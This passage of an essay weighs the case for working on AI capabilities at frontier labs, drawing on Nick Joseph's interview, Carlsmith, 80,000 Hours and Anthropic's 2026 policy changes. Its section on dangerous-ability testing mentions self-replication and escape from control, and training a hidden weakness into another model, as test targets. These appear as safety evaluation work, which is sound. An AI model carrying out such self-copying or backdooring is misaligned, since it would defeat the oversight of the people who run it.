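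80,000 Hours doesn't find the replaceability argument very strong. A job offer is some evidence that a person would do the work better than the runner-up, and so would do more harm if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that these companies are short of talent, and if the post would otherwise have stayed empty, the hire adds the full 1.2 units. If the runner-up then fills an empty post at another lab, the industry as a whole also gains 1.2 units. 80,000 Hours thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to give it much weight, and sees a strong common-sense case against doing work you believe is harmful, even if someone else would do it.

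Expert 8's figure of one part in 6,000 supports a different argument, that one person's share of the work is small. A small share of a very large effect can still matter. If 6,000 equally productive people together brought AGI forward by ten years, each would account for about 15 hours. If talent is concentrated, as Expert 9 believed, and, say, 100 of those people did half the work, each of them would account for about 18 days.

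Whether 18 days is a lot depends on what else the person could do. Expert 8 believed that bringing AGI closer now reduces safety only slightly, and that the benefit of having safety-minded people throughout the field far outweighs that loss. Expert 9 thought a talented person who chose safety work instead would both leave more time before AGI and help make better use of that time.

### Whether the company's overall effect should decide

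In 2025, shortly before starting at Anthropic, Carlsmith compared the AI industry with and without the company and felt worse about the version without it. He thought frontier companies were unusually well placed to do certain good things, such as sharing evidence of alarming behaviour in their models, and that Anthropic was unusually likely to do them. He expected the good it did to outweigh its part in speeding up the AI race, although he was less sure than he wanted to be.

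He also gave reasons to distrust assessments of Anthropic's net effect. A fair comparison, he said, has to include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, and the company may already employ too many of the people who worry about AI safety. He was also wary of any case for Anthropic that relied on the company doing the right thing at a crippling cost to its business.

Carlsmith didn't think his own decision had to depend on the result. He wrote that, as a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever their institution is already doing, so joining a harmful one does harm. But a person's own work can do enough good to outweigh that harm. He knew safety-focused people at institutions he considered more likely to be harmful than Anthropic, and thought they were right to be there.

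Carlsmith's reasoning is more persuasive for safety jobs than for Joseph's job. Carlsmith was going to work on Claude's character, and the Anthropic employees he cited, Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, work on safety. Someone in pretraining has much less room to push against the company's direction, because their work produces a more capable model that the company can use as it chooses. If better models at Anthropic make the world more dangerous, doing that job well does harm, even if the world is better off with Anthropic than without it.

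## Influence from inside and how to judge a lab

Someone who builds a lab's models could still hope to change how the lab behaves. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Joseph said there was no work at Anthropic he wouldn't contribute to. If he came to think a project was bad for the world, he would write his case, send it to the person responsible and discuss it with them, since "just opting out isn't going to actually change it".

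### Raising objections inside a lab

Joseph described what he would do, but he gave no example of an objection that had changed a decision. He was also the head of pretraining, and a memo from someone in that position probably gets more attention than one from a new hire.

Elsewhere in the interview, he said Anthropic would find it hard to break its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which ties the training and release of models to tests for danger, because staff would opt out. He said he would refuse to train a model in breach of the policy, and if he agreed, his team would refuse him. So one person opting out achieves little, but a whole team can stop a project that way.

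In autumn 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how much influence employees can have as a group. The board fired Sam Altman for allegedly being dishonest, employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned and replaced the board. The staff used their influence to overturn a decision by the people who were supposed to keep the company to its mission.

A newcomer has much less power. To change a lab's direction, they would have to reach a senior position, keep their own judgement on the way up, argue against what makes the company money, and survive the backlash. Waiting to warn the public at a critical moment is also hard, because the company can keep its most alarming information among senior staff and a person can usually blow the whistle only once.

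80,000 Hours says that influencing a company's culture or decisions shouldn't be a big reason to take a job there, though it can be a bonus. It thinks safety-minded staff can help act as a company's conscience, especially at a small one, by complaining internally, whistleblowing or resigning. But it expects that this often won't make a difference. It could also backfire, since someone who argues badly may leave colleagues thinking the case for caution is weak. Colleagues also take criticism more seriously when it comes from a high performer, which on a capabilities team means someone who makes the models better.

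### Testing models for dangerous abilities

Capabilities researchers can affect safety more directly by helping to test models. When Joseph spoke, Anthropic's policy defined some dangerous abilities as red lines, such as a model copying itself across the internet while people tried to stop it. The company tested for easier versions of these abilities, so that a model would pass the tests well before it became dangerous. In one test, the model had to train a simple hidden weakness into another language model. If a model passed enough of the tests, Anthropic had to add safeguards or show that the tests were poor.

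A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because the testers didn't try hard enough to draw it out. Joseph's biggest reservation about Anthropic's policy was that testers might miss abilities this way. He wanted the researchers who were best at drawing out abilities to work on the tests, and said the capabilities teams had worked very hard on them for Claude 3. Even a low success rate can be a serious warning, because developers can train a model to succeed more often by rewarding its successes. Joseph said it is often easier to go from 10% to 70% than from 0% to 10%. A skilled tester who gets a model to 10% has found something important that a less skilled one might have missed.

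Joseph made this point about the policy and didn't use it to defend taking a capabilities job. It is a better argument for working on evaluations, where a person can use the same skills without spending most of the year improving the model. People who built a model also have a reason to hope it fails the evaluations, since passing could delay its release. Joseph accepted that the policy relied heavily on good faith. He said he would feel more comfortable with external auditors, but thought this wasn't practical in 2024 because there were no established auditors that everyone trusted. By November 2026 Anthropic had given outside evaluators, including METR, SecureBio and Accenture, "employee-like access" to its models, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

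### Setting an example for other labs

Joseph hoped Anthropic would show other companies that a frontier lab can still prioritise safety. The RSP is the best evidence that it has. Anthropic (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the RSP's announcement in September 2023, and that California and New York have since started to require frontier developers to publish such frameworks. Anthropic has an interest in claiming credit, but 80,000 Hours and Mowshowitz, who is critical of the current version, also think the policy influenced the other two companies.

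It is less clear how far ahead a company has to be for others to copy it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that setting an example works best for the leading company but still works to some extent for others. He acknowledges that being ahead also accelerates the field.

Amodei also wrote that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he wrote, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He was promoting his own company, but if he is right, applicants have some influence on labs before they start work. They could put the same kind of pressure on Anthropic by turning it down and explaining why.

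### Gathering safety-minded people in one company

Joseph preferred that safety-minded people work together, because people who work separately may repeat each other's efforts and never build trust. Wiblin asked whether good safety methods might then stay at Anthropic while other companies built the most capable models. Joseph answered that Anthropic publishes its safety research in as much detail as it can. He hoped that regulation, or policies like the RSP, would give other companies a strong incentive to use that research.

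Carlsmith thought Anthropic might already employ too many of these people. He worried about groupthink, about people becoming less willing to criticise the company, and about the whole field depending too heavily on it. Some of these people might also be more useful elsewhere. He joined anyway because he thought his particular job was notably better at Anthropic and saw some benefit in having more colleagues with a similar focus.

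A group of safety-minded people large enough to refuse an order has more power at one lab than scattered across five. But concentrating at Anthropic means that many of the people best able to recognise a serious mistake by the company will own shares in it, and that other labs will have fewer people willing to object to mistakes there.

### Joseph's tests for an applicant

Joseph suggested that anyone considering capabilities work should try to understand the lab's theory of change, its account of how the work leads to a better outcome. They should ask people there to explain it, decide whether they agree with it, and get the views of safety researchers inside and outside the company. They should then look at the lab's track record and governance, and ask whether they are confident the lab will follow through over the next five years.

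He also described an episode that had reassured him that he was "maybe not doing evil". Before Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus, the largest model in the Claude 3 family, a number of problems came up, and Joseph's team had no capacity for one critical research project. At a staff retreat, he asked Ethan Perez, one of the company's safety leads, for help, and Perez and most of his team spent the next two weeks on it. Joseph concluded that the safety team also believed it was critical for Anthropic to stay on the frontier.

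Two weeks of a team's time is better evidence of what it believes than a statement would be, and the story suggests that its support was sincere. But people also help colleagues in an emergency without first deciding whether their employer should be building frontier models. Even if the whole team believed in the strategy, that wouldn't make it right. Researchers who thought a safety-minded company should stay off the frontier were less likely to be working at Anthropic. This is why Joseph's advice to consult people outside the lab is important.

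An applicant should also find out whether capabilities teams help with safety work, not only the reverse. The capabilities teams' work on the Claude 3 tests counts in Anthropic's favour. By contrast, OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on keeping future, far more capable AI under control, lacked influence even though the company had publicly promised it 20% of its computing power. The team reportedly never received that share. Several senior members left in spring 2024, citing a lack of support, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

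Governance is harder to judge from outside. Joseph pointed to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company. It elects some of the board and will eventually elect most of it. Wiblin replied that OpenAI's nonprofit board had also looked powerful on paper. Joseph defended the trust's authority but agreed that a lab ultimately needs a culture in which everyone takes the risks seriously.

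### Pay, shares and belief in the company

80,000 Hours warns that asking a company's staff about its plans tends to give a biased picture. Most will answer honestly, but a company ends up with employees who believe in its decisions. 80,000 Hours advises applicants to look for signs that require the company to give something up, such as large expenditures and corporate deals.

Former employees can't always correct outsiders' impressions of a lab. Before May 2024, the month of Joseph's interview, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or revealing that the agreements existed. Anyone reassured by former staff's silence would have been misled.

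Pay can also keep people in jobs they have come to think are harmful. Companies often reward employees for staying, at least for the first few years, and 80,000 Hours reports that some people don't leave as soon as they think they should. Shares also create a conflict, because an employee who persuades the company to give up revenue for safety may make themselves poorer. Carlsmith planned to manage his finances so that he would be comfortable with leaving Anthropic and with its shares losing value, but he accepted that some risk of distortion remained. Joseph's tests are about the lab, so an applicant should also ask whether they could still afford to quit in three years.

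People who join a company also lend it some of their reputation. Carlsmith worried that safety-minded people who work at AI companies lead outsiders to trust those companies too much. He wrote his essay partly to make clear how far his endorsement went, and said he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than he thought was typical at Anthropic. Before joining, he and the company agreed that he could write freely about AI and would need its approval only to write about his work there.

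### The 2026 revision of Anthropic's safety policy

Joseph said people should lose trust in Anthropic if it publicly changed the RSP in a way that everyone thought was silly and that actually added risk.

Wiblin had described how Anthropic might come under pressure to change its policy. As its models became more capable, it would have to protect them from the best state-backed hackers, which nobody knew how to do. It would then have to choose between a long pause and a weaker policy. Joseph said it should pause and put all its efforts into safety and security. If that failed, he said, it should make the case to governments and other companies that the danger was imminent. He was more optimistic than Wiblin that they would listen.

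In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy before reaching those levels. The old version specified the safeguards required at each capability level and included a commitment to pause, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from more ambitious safeguards it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic also promised to publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. Outside experts must review the reports in certain circumstances.

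Anthropic explained that its tests had been less decisive than it had hoped. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. More powerful models were available by the time longer studies finished. Results like these were too weak to persuade other companies and governments to act, and American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also thought the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company, and cited a RAND report that described the highest level of security as "currently not possible". Most of this is close to what Wiblin had feared.

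In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz responded that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments. He thought it would now decide whether a release's benefits exceeded its risks based on arguments that it found reasonable itself. He also thought the company had changed some earlier requirements when they became inconvenient.

A serious argument for the change is that a company's staff have a strong incentive to call a model safe if calling it dangerous would force the company to stop while its rivals carried on. Some safety-minded people inside Anthropic wanted the new policy partly for this reason. They had influence, though Mowshowitz would say the company ended up with a weaker policy.

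Joseph's condition for losing trust was not met, since informed people disagreed about whether the change was a mistake. But that condition is too lenient to help an applicant much, because companies can usually find reasonable people to defend a change. Someone who joined in May 2024 because Anthropic had committed to pausing would have lost that assurance within 21 months, well inside Joseph's five years. Applicants should also check that they are reading the current text, since Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July.

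Goals that aren't binding can still lead a lab to do safety work. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building its own method for finding jailbreaks in the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match or beat the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed in October, almost three months early. Anthropic graded the result itself, and meeting the goal didn't require it to hold back a product.

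### Departures, warnings and a delayed release

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is some evidence that a capabilities researcher can spend years at the leading labs without coming to trust how they behave. It doesn't show how hard he tried to change them or whether anyone listened.

The resignation did prompt a former colleague, Joe Benton, to speak up. He had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier to join METR and had planned to explain the move later. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind is too damaging. If so, safety-minded staff could persuade their managers and still find that the company felt unable to act. Benton's move also shows that people can leave a lab without giving up influence, now that METR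 can examine Anthropic's models with employee-like access.

In October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind today's AI, called on safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. He was writing from outside, so his appeal is weak evidence of how much influence those staff have, but he had experience of misjudging his own work. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) wrote that for a long time he had played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. Joseph told people to think the question through and use their best judgement. Someone already in a capabilities job has to do this under the pressure Bengio described, often with a large salary and shares at stake.

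On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. The report, which drew on more than two dozen sources, shows that concern had spread well beyond the people who resigned, but not whether it was affecting decisions.

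Six days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed releasing its latest model and limited employees' use of it. The company gave itself six more weeks to improve its safeguards. Joseph had said in 2024 that Anthropic should do this with a model whose safeguards weren't ready, and it did so even after dropping its commitment to pause. This is also the kind of costly action that 80,000 Hours tells applicants to look for.

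The employees' fears may have contributed to the delay, but nothing public establishes that they did. Amodei said Anthropic delayed because the filters for detecting misuse weren't yet good enough for more capable models. According to CyberScoop, he also suggested that Anthropic wouldn't hold back alone while competitors moved ahead. He said the company could wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. If it waited while a rival released a stronger model, that would be much better evidence that safety concerns can stop a launch.
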